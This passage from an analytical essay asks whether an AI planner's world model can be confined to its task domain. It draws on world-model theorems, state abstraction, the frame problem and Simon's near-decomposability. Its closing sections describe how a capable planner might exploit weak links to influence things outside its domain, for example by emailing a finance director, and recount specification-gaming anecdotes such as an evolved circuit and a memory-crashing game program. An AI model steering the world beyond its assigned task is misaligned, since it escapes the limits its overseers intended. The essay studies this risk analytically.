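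Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average regret, so the agent can fail at some goals. This limits how often the agent can bet wrongly, and the limit is stricter when the wrong choice lowers the chance of success more. Suppose the agent's success rate is 5 per cent below the best possible. On bets where the two sides have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, it can choose the wrong side at most about 6 per cent of the time. On bets at 55 and 45 per cent, it can be wrong more than a quarter of the time. A competent agent must therefore make the distinctions that matter most, but it can be vague about the rest. Nayebi also finds that tests divided into separate blocks favour agents whose internal information is divided in a similar way, although whoever sets the tests chooses the blocks.

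### Who chooses the states

As Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between states when its goals never depend on the difference. This limits what any of these theorems can contribute to the question of boundaries.

If *S* contains the rooms of a house and a cleaning robot is competent at every goal about those rooms, its policy contains a model of the house. If *S* also contains the street and the robot is competent at goals about the street, its policy contains a model of the street too. Neither result establishes whether cleaning the house well requires knowing about the street. Similarly, a planner that is competent at goals about every part of the outside world *w* must have a model of *w*, but that doesn't establish whether designing proteins requires such competence.

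The theorems therefore support a version of premise 2 about generality. A planner that can achieve many different goals in an environment must have a broad model of it, but a planner that is very good at a single goal may not have one. If a system built to do almost any task is as competent as the theorems require, it already contains the broad model, and assigning it only medical work doesn't remove that model.

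Some of the assumptions also fit real domains badly. The 2025 proof relies on returning to the same state repeatedly, but a patient who has died can't return to an earlier state, and a drug company may not get a second chance at a trial. Real environments also change over time. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are simple and suspect more realistic ones would require at least as much of the agent.

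They also conclude that training an agent to do a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn such a model, the agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. If medicine depends on everything, as some people believe, a planner given a medical task might end up modelling the whole world, or it might just be mediocre at medicine.

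### Models that leave things out

Another line of research asks how much a planner can ignore. A state abstraction is a simplified description that treats several states as one. With *d* for the state of the domain and *w* for everything else, the relevant abstraction keeps *d* and drops *w*. The boundary is exact if, for every available action *a* and every *w*,

- the reward *R*(*d*, *w*, *a*) is the same as *R*(*d*, *a*), and
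- the probability *P*(*d*′ | *d*, *w*, *a*) is the same as *P*(*d*′ | *d*, *a*).

This means neither the rewards nor what happens next inside the domain depends on anything left out. The boundary is approximate if dropping *w* changes each of these quantities by at most a small ε.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, describe Upworld, a grid of ten rows and four columns in which the agent earns a reward for reaching the top. The column makes no difference, so the agent can treat the 40 squares as ten rows and still act perfectly. But they also generated a random environment with 100 states, no two of which were exactly alike, so an exact abstraction couldn't merge any of them.

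An exact boundary means the planner doesn't need to model *w* and has no reason to steer it, because changes to *w* never come back to affect the rewards or the domain. The planner's actions can still change *w*, so an exact boundary isn't an effect boundary. The boundary also depends on the available actions. A protein designer that can only run calculations might have an exact boundary around its chemistry and then lose it if given an email account, because what happens after it sends a message depends on the reader.

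A model can also be wrong about the domain itself and still be good enough. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model needs to get right only what affects the planner's estimates of value. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which is the standard step for calculating how good a state is. For a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a value to each state, the update is

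T_π *v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′)],

the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model that predicts the action will always lead to a state worth 5 is wrong, but it gives the same update because the expected value is 5 in both cases. With a different value function, the updates could differ.

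As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left. Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly this happens. In an environment with ten states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. With two suitably independent policies and five independent value functions, at most 100 remain free, and with ten value functions none do. In their experiments on small control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better decisions than models trained to predict transitions, especially when capacity was small.

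This fits the theorems about general agents. A planner with few purposes can use a model that is wrong about many things, but each new purpose reduces how much the model can get wrong. Grimm and colleagues also assume that the agent starts with a well-defined set of states, so value equivalence doesn't determine where the environment ends either.

### What a small error costs

Few real boundaries are exact. How much a planner loses by relying on an approximate one depends on its discount factor γ, a number below 1. A reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its full amount. With γ = 0.9 the planner looks roughly ten steps ahead, and with γ = 0.99 roughly a hundred.

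Abel and colleagues first consider an abstraction that merges states only if the value of each action in them differs by at most ε, where the value is the total discounted reward from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. A planner that uses this abstraction loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this gives:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest possible total reward | 10 | 100 |
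| Maximum loss | 200ε | 20,000ε |
| Maximum loss for ε = 0.001 | 0.2 (2% of the highest total) | 20 (20%) |
| Value of ε at which the bound guarantees nothing | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Looking ten times further ahead multiplies the possible loss by 100, or by ten as a share of the highest possible reward.

The guarantee is much weaker for an approximate boundary, which allows small errors in rewards and transitions. The loss is at most 2ε(1 + γ(|*S*| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |*S*| is the number of states in the full environment. The number of states matters because the definition limits the error for each destination separately, so small errors over many destinations can add up. With just 100 states, the bound guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about one in 18,000 for γ = 0.9, or about one in 2 million for γ = 0.99.

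These are worst cases, and an actual planner might lose far less. Still, even in ordinary situations, the same oversight can lose a planner more reward when its horizon is longer. Suppose a planner receives a reward of 1 per step until some outside event ends the project, with a 0.1 per cent chance at each step, and that it could have prevented the event without giving up any reward if it had taken the event into account. By ignoring the event, it loses about 0.9 per cent of its total reward when γ is 0.9 and about 9 per cent when γ is 0.99.

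Losses can also be sudden. In one of Abel and colleagues' tests, a simulated taxi has to deliver passengers. Coarser abstractions did no harm up to a point, but then performance collapsed because the taxi had lost information it needed to complete the job. In the random environment, which offered many nearly optimal policies, performance declined smoothly. A task like getting a drug approved may be more like the taxi's, since a planner that overlooks one essential requirement may get nothing for the rest of its work.

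Abel and colleagues note that finding an exact abstraction often requires solving the full problem first, which defeats the purpose. Approximate abstractions are easier to find, but somebody still has to establish that *w* makes little difference, which means examining at least some of what the planner was supposed to ignore.

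## The frame problem and the judgment of relevance

A planner saves work by leaving part of the world out of its model only if something has already determined what it can leave out. AI researchers ran into this difficulty in 1969, in what looked like a technical problem in logic, and called it the frame problem. Philosophers later used the name for the much wider question of how a mind with limited time can tell what is relevant without checking everything it knows.

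### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a machine to plan by proving, in formal logic, that a series of actions would reach a goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the phone book and dials it, and the machine has to prove that this leads to a conversation. The proof failed because the premises didn't rule out that looking up the number made the telephone disappear. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after using the phone book.

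The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. A machine has one rule that painting an object gives it a new colour and another that moving an object gives it a new position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The machine also needs a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another stating that painting it doesn't change its position. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *MN* of these axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

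The obvious remedy is a general rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A machine that has concluded that the object is still blue must keep that conclusion even after learning that the move ended in a pot of red paint.

Logicians therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. One difficulty with these logics was the Yale shooting problem, which Hanks and McDermott published in 1987. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires at a victim. The sensible story is that the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. But a simple non-monotonic logic also allows a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Each story breaks the rule that things stay the same only once, so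 the logic gives no grounds for preferring the sensible one. Later systems handle such cases, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the technical problem is now "more-or-less solved".

The solutions still need somebody to choose the properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so that turning it off changes every particle in the universe. Most things stay the same only if we describe the world in sensible terms, and the logic doesn't specify those terms, just as the theorems about world models don't specify the list of states.

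### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known version of the wider problem is a story in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, sees the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but it hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

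The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. In the same room, it proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

So the designers decide to teach their next robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room and appears to do nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

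R1's mistake is like that of early planning programs that treated everything as unchanged unless an action's description mentioned it. Dennett points out that such a program would carry a plate of turkey sandwiches to the table and still record the turkey as being in the kitchen. R2D1's mistake is harder to fix because the robot has to examine an implication before labelling it irrelevant, so the labels save no time.

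Dennett also retells McCarthy's story about a man who is given a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. The man proposes walking upstream to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and when he hears the correct answer, he objects that the boat might leak. His suggestions resemble Yudkowsky's list of ways to win a physical game of chess. The puzzle's wording doesn't rule out such answers, but most people avoid them because they understand what kind of answer the questioner wants. That understanding might not be enough to confine an artificial planner. If its score depends only on getting everyone across, it may have a reason to use a helicopter even when it can predict that the questioner doesn't want one.

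### Whether anything could be relevant

Fodor thought that some parts of the mind do have a knowledge boundary. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Knowing the lines are equal doesn't affect the process that produces the appearance. Fodor called such a process "encapsulated". He thought encapsulation helped make perception fast and protected animals from the danger of seeing whatever they hoped to see.

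He thought that reasoning was different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his key claims was that anything could be relevant when a person works out the consequences of an action or a scientist tests a theory. For example, astronomers detected helium in the sun's light decades before chemists isolated it on Earth, but a list made in advance of what could matter to chemistry would probably not have included sunlight.

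What is relevant in a situation depends on the purpose. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A designer could write down what is relevant in each situation, but the robot would still have to recognise which situation it is in, and to do that it must pick out the situation's relevant features. Dreyfus concluded that this leads to a regress, with each context needing a broader one to interpret it.

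One reply is that people don't meet Fodor's standard either. They overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, as beginners at chess often do, so a machine that sometimes overlooks things may be no less rational. Fodor answered that this excuses the mistakes but doesn't explain how people decide where to stop looking.

Other critics deny that the problem is so deep. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) describes the philosophers' objections to computational theories of mind as "merely superficially related" to the original puzzle. *Contra Isotropy* takes its title from Fodor's word for the principle that any belief may bear on any other. It traces the principle to a picture of the universe as a single connected causal system, and argues that the principle conflicts with how people ordinarily judge relevance and with well-established scientific methods. In *On Fodor's Problem*,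 Carruthers sketches how a mind built from specialised modules could still think flexibly. Sentences of natural language would combine what the modules produce, another component would generate new suppositions, and the mind would assess these with the same principles it uses to judge what other people say. He suggests that a computer could do all this in a reasonable time, but his proposal is not a working system.

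Even if Fodor was right that each fact matters in some situation or other, it doesn't follow that there is any situation in which every fact matters. His claim supports the view that nobody can fix a domain's boundary in advance, but not the view that a planner must model everything.

### Small worlds

Decision theory has its own version of the problem. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage set out what became the standard theory of choosing by probabilities and utilities. Applied in full, the theory would have a person make only one decision in a lifetime, the choice of a plan that covers every contingency. Savage compared this to the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasted it with crossing bridges when you come to them. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap.

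The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, says that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his decision theory outside a small world. In Savage's text, those words describe the principle "look before you leap" taken to extremes, and he went on to defend that principle as the proper subject of his theory. But he agreed that people can use it only by confining their attention to a small world.

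Savage's example was a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Each of these three outcomes is certain in the small world but a gamble in the larger one. The convertible is a good buy only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would buy neither car if he expected an illness in the family. Savage said that he couldn't formulate criteria for choosing small worlds, and suspected that this was a matter of judgment and experience for which no sharp general rules exist.

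He also showed that a badly chosen small world can seem sound when judged only by the choices made within it. Suppose a woman thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and an umbrella is worth 3 to her if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. A ticket that wins the umbrella if it rains is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to her, and one that wins it if the day is dry is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Somebody who assumes the umbrella has a fixed value would infer that she considers rain three times as likely as dry weather, with a probability of 0.75. Her choices between such tickets can be consistent, so they don't reveal the error. The same could happen to a planner that treats "an approved drug" as a prize of fixed value when its value depends on who wins the next election. Its choices might pass every test of consistency within pharmacology and still rest on the wrong probabilities.

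### A strike at the laboratory

The frame problem gives reasons both for and against domain boundaries. Suppose the designers of a laboratory planner restrict its model to cells, reagents and equipment. Then the couriers go on strike and a shipment of frozen cells thaws in a depot, or a new government suspends the grant that pays for the work. The designers could add couriers and grants to the model, but the next surprise might come from something they hadn't thought of. The planner will sometimes do worse than one with a broader model, and nobody can predict when.

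However, people with no model of labour relations run laboratories well every day. Dennett suggests that people seldom paint themselves into corners because they make up for sloppy planning by remembering stories about others' mistakes and checking their progress often. A scientist who expects a delivery on Tuesday will notice on Wednesday that it hasn't come, and only then does she need to think about couriers. This works when discovering a mistake late does little harm, but it wouldn't have helped R1, which could learn of its mistake only from the explosion.

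Ignoring things can even be the best policy. Suppose a courier strike disrupts the laboratory in one month out of 50, and the scientist loses 40 hours of work, half of which she could save by foreseeing the strike. Foresight would then save her an average of 24 minutes a month (20 hours divided by 50 months). If following the news about couriers takes longer than that, she should ignore it.

This is a good objection to the claim that skill requires modelling everything, but it depends on how long it takes to consider each thing. A machine that could read the same news in a second would have a reason to read it. Skilled people's habit of ignoring most of the world is therefore only limited evidence that a much faster planner would do the same. The faster planner would still have to leave out a great deal, because just 100 facts form about 10³⁰ combinations that might matter, and no increase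 in speed makes it practical to check them all.

### Knowledge held and knowledge used

The argument that a good planner must know about the wider world can be about the knowledge it has available or the knowledge it uses in a particular plan. Dennett shows how much these can differ by imagining that R1D1 has the correct probability of every effect of its actions. It knows that the bomb has a 0.997 probability of staying on the wagon, but it also knows the probability that the room will contain no live elephants, and it must find the relevant probability before the bomb explodes. Dennett writes that it needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

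*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes the harsh criticism of CYC, a project to write down common-sense knowledge for machines. The project used huge resources and had rather unimpressive results. A machine also needs a way to apply what it knows to real problems, so early AI researchers turned to planning, where they encountered the frame problem.

The theorems about general agents recover a model from an agent's choices across many different goals. They can therefore show that the agent has a broad model available without showing that it uses much of that model for any one goal. For example, a person making a sandwich knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives but has probably never used that fact.

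Safety depends on both what a planner knows and what it treats as relevant. A planner has a reason to steer the outside world only if the model it uses for the decision includes that world. A protein-designing AI that knows about politics but never consults this knowledge behaves like a planner with a knowledge boundary. But the boundary lasts only until something makes politics seem relevant, and an obstacle to the task is likely to do that. Removing the knowledge altogether gives a firmer boundary, but the planner then can't understand why a shipment is late if the cause is political.

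### Language models

Large language models, which are trained on text, seem to have avoided the logical frame problem. Nobody writes frame axioms for them, and a current model will readily generate the correct answer, that the painted object is blue and in the garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical problem doesn't come up in the daily work of researchers who don't use symbolic representations, although some philosophers argue that a version of it arises for neural networks too.

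These models select what is relevant in a way that is rather surprising in light of Dennett's story. In the standard design, a mechanism called attention scores every earlier piece of text in the model's context (the text it is currently processing) and gives the higher-scoring pieces more influence. This is exhaustive, like R2D1's method, but each score takes so little computation that the model can finish in time. The model learned how to score during training, so nobody had to write rules of relevance. It also doesn't go fact by fact through the knowledge it acquired in training.

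Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested how well thirteen models, counting one compressed version separately, judge relevance. Each model played a city guide who knows ten facts about the city, including an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosa in bloom. It had to say which facts affected the route to the library and which it could ignore. A further question added that the path near the café was closed and the visitor wanted to go on to a museum by train. The café and the train delays could therefore be irrelevant at first and then become important.

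Oka ran the test five times per model and scored the answers out of 60, with ten points for each of six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update. Several of the commercial models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored consistently high. The open models varied more, but all had fewer than four billion parameters, so their results may reflect their small size.

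The test shows that models can sort a short list sensibly and re-sort it when the goal changes. It doesn't show that they have solved the wider frame problem, because Oka had already narrowed the facts about the city to ten. R1's designers could have saved it by giving it a list of ten facts that included "the bomb is on the wagon". Newer models would probably score higher, but that wouldn't answer this objection.

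For a model that works as an agent, searching files and web pages as it goes, much of the problem is now deciding what to look up. Search technology is of limited help with that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a search engine can find every page mentioning both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but that the mystery is how anyone would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant. An agent planning an experiment can immediately find out about a courier strike if it thinks to search for one.

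A general-purpose model may well raise the question of strikes, because it was trained on a great deal of text about them. Designers can limit its context to protein data and delivery schedules, but they can't assume that this also limits the knowledge it uses. One schedule entry attributing a late shipment to "industrial action" could be enough for the model to draw on what it learned about strikes.

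## Near-decomposability as a ground for natural boundaries

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description of reality can leave out nearly all the possible interactions. He called this the "empty world hypothesis". It may explain why people can ignore most of the world in whatever they are doing. If he was right, some domains may have boundaries whether or not anybody draws them.

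### The building and its cubicles

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

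We can write *r*ᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. If we list the cubicles room by room, the matrix of these rates has its large entries in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Simon states two propositions about systems with such a matrix:

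- In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

In the building, the aggregate is a room's average temperature. Once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to track how the building's temperatures change from then on.

The mathematics comes from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), which showed that as the entries outside the blocks approach zero, the system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, an AI paper that extends the method, adds that each subsystem must have only one "significant characteristic root". Roughly, everything inside a subsystem has to settle quickly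 except for one slowly changing quantity. A room with a large walk-in safe that warms up slowly would need a second variable for the safe's temperature.

### Two rooms in numbers

To illustrate with numbers that aren't Simon's, suppose rooms A and B have two cubicles each. Heat flows at a rate of 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between each cubicle and its counterpart in the other room.

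| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

If A1 is warmer than A2, A1 cools and A2 warms, each at a rate of 1 per hour, so the difference between them shrinks at about 2 per hour. Its time constant, the time it takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value, is about half an hour. The difference between the rooms' averages shrinks at 0.02 per hour, so its time constant is 50 hours.

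| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30.0° | 20.0° | 20.0° | 10.0° |
| 3 hours | 24.7° | 24.7° | 15.3° | 15.3° |
| 50 hours | 21.8° | 21.8° | 18.2° | 18.2° |
| 250 hours | 20.0° | 20.0° | 20.0° | 20.0° |

A planner that controls room A for the next hour can ignore room B, because a gap of 10 degrees between the rooms changes A's average by only about 0.1 degrees in that time. To plan for the next week, it must account for B's average temperature, but not for the separate temperatures of B's two cubicles. Starting both cubicles at 15 degrees instead of 20 and 10 would have changed every temperature in room A by less than a hundredth of a degree.

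So room A has an approximate boundary, and adding a single number to the planner's model makes it much better. In a building of 100 rooms with 100 cubicles each, a planner managing one room would need that room's 100 cubicle temperatures and the average temperatures of the other 99 rooms, rather than all 10,000 cubicle temperatures. This is a good reply to the claim that if a domain depends on many things, the planner needs a detailed model of them.

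### Why such systems might be common

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all those we can imagine, and he used a parable to explain why we should still expect them in nature. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with about 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus answers the phone, the watch he is working on falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

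Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added. Tempus then finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes a subassembly in about nine of every ten (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact ratio is closer to 2,000, which would still put Tempus out of business. Simon's estimate was higher because he counted only about five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them run to all ten.

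Simon argued that complex things evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms along the way. The complex things we find should therefore mostly be made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts, because other designs haven't had time to evolve. He found this structure in chemistry, where the covalent bonds inside a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10. He also found it in organisations, because people can hold only one conversation at a time and mostly deal with a few colleagues.

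The parable explains less than it seems to. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that both watchmakers already know how to build a watch, whereas evolution has to search for a design that works. They also note that a car's engine is clearly a module, but its connections to the rest of the car are essential to how it works. Similarly, the subassemblies of Hora's watch are independent while he is building them, but in the finished watch a fault in one can stop all the others.

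Simon also acknowledged that if some important complex systems lack this structure, people may fail to notice or understand them, because working out their behavior would take more memory and calculation than people have. The world may therefore look more divided than it is. He thought the evolutionary explanation was "at least half the truth". The possibility that human limits explain the rest matters a good deal for AI, because a planner with far more memory and computing power might find usable connections in systems that people have dismissed as noise.

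### Consumers and input-output tables

Economies mostly fit the pattern too, according to Simon. The price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others and on a few aggregates, such as the average price level. Tables of the flows between industries show this structure, except that consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. When household incomes fall, bakers, carmakers and cinemas lose customers.

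In the building, consumption would be like a corridor with a thin partition between it and every room. A planner in one room would have to model the corridor's temperature, even when planning only an hour ahead, but it could still ignore the other rooms in the short run. The exception therefore weakens the case for boundaries around single industries, but it doesn't show that a planner has to model the whole economy.

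More recent work suggests that finding the blocks is harder than the example makes it look. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, observes that the matrices of real complex systems often don't have large entries in blocks and small ones elsewhere. Yang therefore splits the matrix into several, one for each order of magnitude of interaction, and builds the hierarchy from the strongest links to the weakest. Mathematics alone usually doesn't determine where one order of magnitude ends and the next begins, so the analyst decides based on knowledge of the field and the accuracy the problem requires.

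Yang also notes that a system can be described by several networks, because its parts interact in several ways, and that the analyst must pick the type of interaction relevant to the problem. A hospital and a gas field are far apart in a network of patients and staff, but they may be only a few links apart in a network of helium deliveries. Looking for a natural boundary therefore requires deciding which interactions count, much as applying the theorems about world models requires deciding what the states are.

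Drawing boundaries too tightly can also make the work worse. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) finds that dividing a complex system into modules that are too fine leads to cycling with no improvement in performance. For example, when two teams are designing an electric car, one might enlarge the battery for more range, and the other might strengthen the frame to carry it. The extra weight then reduces the range, so the first team enlarges the battery again.

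### Weak links with large effects

A link that is weak on average can still matter a great deal. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, agreed that complex systems need hierarchy but found Simon "a little optimistic" about the connections that cut across it. Those connections are nonlinear, meaning their effects aren't proportional to their causes, so their effects are hard to predict. Cilliers suggested thinking of complex systems as "decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time".

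*Simon on complexity*, a blog post about Simon's later work, applies a similar criticism to societies. A broken phone chain or one leader's defection might determine whether a street protest grows or fades. Simon discussed chaos in the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, but he didn't give up near-decomposability. The post presents its protest example as speculation. Even if the example is right, it supports only part of the case against boundaries, because chaos makes it harder to know in advance what will matter but also makes events outside a boundary harder to steer.

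Watson and Pollack have an example that is more awkward for Simon, because the effect is both large and predictable. They describe a network of four genes, each either high or low, in two modules, with strong links inside each module and weaker ones between them. If both genes in one module are low, the other module is most stable when both of its genes are low, and if both are high, it is most stable when both are high. So the weaker links between modules can reverse which state is the most stable. The modules are still partly independent, because a module's own structure prevents its most stable state from being one gene high and the other low. That leaves two of the four possible states, and the state of the other module determines which of them is the most stable.

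Many technical problems may have this form. Suppose chemistry alone can narrow a drug to two good versions, a pill and an injection that must stay cold. The better choice depends on whether the clinics have refrigerators. The designer needs only this one fact from outside the laboratory, but ignoring it could ruin the project.

Boundaries can also move. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha's method for finding modules in dynamical systems shows that the modules can change with the system's state, the timescale and the kind of disturbance. Two departments may be almost independent when a photocopier breaks but closely connected when the budget is cut.

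### Counting the links

Other research bounds how much distant things can matter to a planner, even when the links are strong. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) studies networks of agents, such as traffic lights, where each light might be directly affected only by those at neighbouring junctions. It shows that when the influence of other agents shrinks exponentially with distance, an agent can accurately estimate the value of its actions from its own neighbourhood.

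*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) gives a simple argument that influence always shrinks in this way if each agent responds only to its neighbours and future rewards are discounted. Influence travels one link per time step. Something more than *k* links away can't affect an agent's rewards until step *k* + 1, when a reward counts for only γᵏ⁺¹ of its full amount. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, everything farther away than *k* links can therefore change the value of an action by at most

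γᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, the highest possible total reward is 10. Ignoring everything more than 20 links away can change the value by at most 1.1, and with a cutoff of 50 links the change is at most 0.05. The guarantee weakens as the planner looks further ahead, and *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) notes that it doesn't hold in general for a planner that maximizes its long-run average reward.

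This result supports natural boundaries, but it is more useful for traffic lights than for people. If everybody knew 100 people and none of these circles overlapped, five links would reach 10 billion people. Real circles overlap a lot, but 20 links would still reach nearly everyone. A planner with an email account also doesn't have to respond only to its neighbours, because it can write to a stranger on another continent, who is then one link away.

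### When somebody is looking for the weak links

Simon's account describes how a system behaves when nobody is searching it for weak links, as when heat spreads between rooms. An AI planner might search for those links if affecting another part of the system would raise its score.

It could do so by creating a much larger difference than usual across a weak link. When room B is 10 degrees warmer than room A, the link between them warms A by about 0.1 degrees in an hour. If B were 500 degrees warmer, the same link would warm A by about 5 degrees in an hour. The planner could also strengthen the link, because the ε that made A nearly independent was small only while the building's doors were closed. Opening doors that raised the rate between the rooms from 0.01 to 1 would cut the time constant for their difference from 50 hours to half an hour.

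Simon wrote that departmental boundaries in an organisation play very much the same role as the walls in the building. But he noted in the same paper that nerve cells and telephone wires allow specific, strong interactions over great distances. A company's records might show that only one message in a hundred goes from the laboratory to the finance department, and most of those may be about expense claims. The low volume of messages doesn't limit what a single, carefully written email from the laboratory could persuade the finance director to do.

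Another computer search, like the one that produced the accidental radio, found a weak link that nobody was thinking about. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to rearrange a chip's circuits so that they could distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the algorithm had a perfect solution. Thompson then switched off the elements that weren't connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. It had depended on some subtle electromagnetic coupling with the disconnected elements. It also worked only at the laboratory's temperatures.

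Another anecdote comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs competed at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One program won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The link between the position on the board and the opponent's memory was too weak to matter for ordinary moves, but it decided games when a program made a move that no sensible player would have considered.

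The example shows that the usual evidence for a boundary falls short of what the theory requires. An approximate boundary has to hold for every action available to the planner, but observing a system's normal behavior tests the boundary only against what people usually do or how heat usually flows. A capable planner is likely to try other actions. However, Thompson's algorithm and the noughts-and-crosses program found their links by trial and error, over many attempts that used almost no resources. A planner in a hospital can't run 5,000 generations of trials on the hospital, so it would have to predict which links work.

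### How much a planner can do with them

Many weak links would be as useless to a planner as the pebble's pull on the moon. Even where a planner has influence, it may be very crude. In the building example, suppose that all four cubicles start at the same temperature and the planner heats A1 by 10 degrees in a single burst. Room B eventually warms by 2.5 degrees, but its two cubicles never differ by more than about 0.02 degrees, because heat spreads within the room much faster than it arrives. The planner can therefore warm B as a whole, but it can hardly choose which cubicle to warm.

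A planner may also need to know very little about what lies on the other side of a boundary. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, give the example of a waiter who needs to know how long the food will take but not how the cook prepares it. They prove that an agent can replace everything outside its own part of a problem with a summary of how the outside influences that part and still act as well as it could with the full model. Unlike Simon's approximation, this replacement is exact even when the links between the parts are strong.

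But the proof assumes that the full model is available in advance. The summary can also be complicated, because it may depend on what has happened so far, and it is correct only if the cook follows a given policy. If the waiter discovers that the cook works faster after a compliment, and the original model left out compliments, the waiter needs a new summary.

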